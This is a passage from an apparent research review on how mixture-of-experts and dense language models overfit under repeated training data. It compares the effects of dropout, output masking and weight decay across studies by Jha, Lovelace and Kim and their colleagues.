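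The dense models lost little performance until they repeated the text more than eight times. The mixture-of-experts models had already degraded noticeably at four repetitions, but they stayed ahead of the dense models up to 16 repetitions and fell behind at 32. The more total parameters a model had, the sooner it overfitted. A dense model with 200 million parameters degraded about as fast as mixture-of-experts models with 158 and 244 million in total, although the latter used only 80 million at a time. The pattern held for web text, code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles.

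The router's behaviour partly explains this. In models with 80 million active parameters, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one check to the next after a tenth of training, and over 95% did by the end. Each expert therefore trains on nearly the same tokens in every pass over the data. With four of 64 experts active for each token, an expert receives one token in 16 on average, or about 3 million of 50 million different tokens.

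Repetition also made the experts more specialised. When Jha and colleagues switched off one expert in a trained model, the loss rose more if the model had trained on repeated text. From no repetition to 32 repetitions, this increase in loss grew 1.1-fold in models with 16 experts and 2.3-fold in models with 128. Dropout reduced both specialisation and overfitting but did not make the router less stable. This suggests that what each expert learns matters more than how the router assigns tokens.

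A high dropout rate raised the loss when there was little repetition, consistent with the single-pass experiments, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. Output masking, which sets the entire output of an expert or of a layer's experts to zero for randomly chosen tokens, had a similar benefit. Masking all of a layer's experts did less harm than dropout when there was little repetition. None of the methods matched training on the same number of new tokens.

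New text of a related kind also helped. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated scientific papers with web text that the model read only once, the loss on scientific papers rose less with repetition. Adding web text did not help with code, perhaps because code resembles web text less.

At extreme repetition, the held-out loss fell again after its peak. This resembles double descent, with the number of repetitions in place of model size. The formula of Lovelace and colleagues, whose experiments stopped at 16 passes, cannot describe this fall because its overfitting term only grows with repetition.

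### Whether weight decay helps mixture-of-experts models

Jha and colleagues also tried weight decay and found only small differences, within the variation between runs. They tested values from 0.05 to 0.4, while the best values in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were all 0.8 or higher. This may explain why Jha and colleagues' result seems to contradict the other studies.

The narrow range may not be the whole reason. In Lovelace and colleagues' fits, the overfitting constant P fell by 44% between decay values of 0.1 and 0.5, so some benefit might have appeared below 0.4. Short training could have hidden it by giving weight decay less time to take effect. The runs with 80 million active parameters lasted about 4,000 steps, compared with roughly 12,000 for Kim and colleagues' 300-million model at its best setting.

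Kim and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 300 million active parameters on 200 million tokens. After they tuned all its settings, it did best with a weight decay of 1.6 and eight passes over the data. Its loss was 3.577, against 3.587 for the dense model. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the two models did about equally well.

That model had about 0.7 different tokens per active parameter, close to the 0.6 at which Jha and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models did worse than the dense ones. Strong weight decay may therefore have prevented the extra overfitting. But Kim and colleagues' model had only eight experts, and its training text was repeated only eight times, compared with 32 times for Jha and colleagues' models. Testing decay values above 0.8 at 32 repetitions, with many experts, would show whether weight decay can do for these models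 what dropout does.
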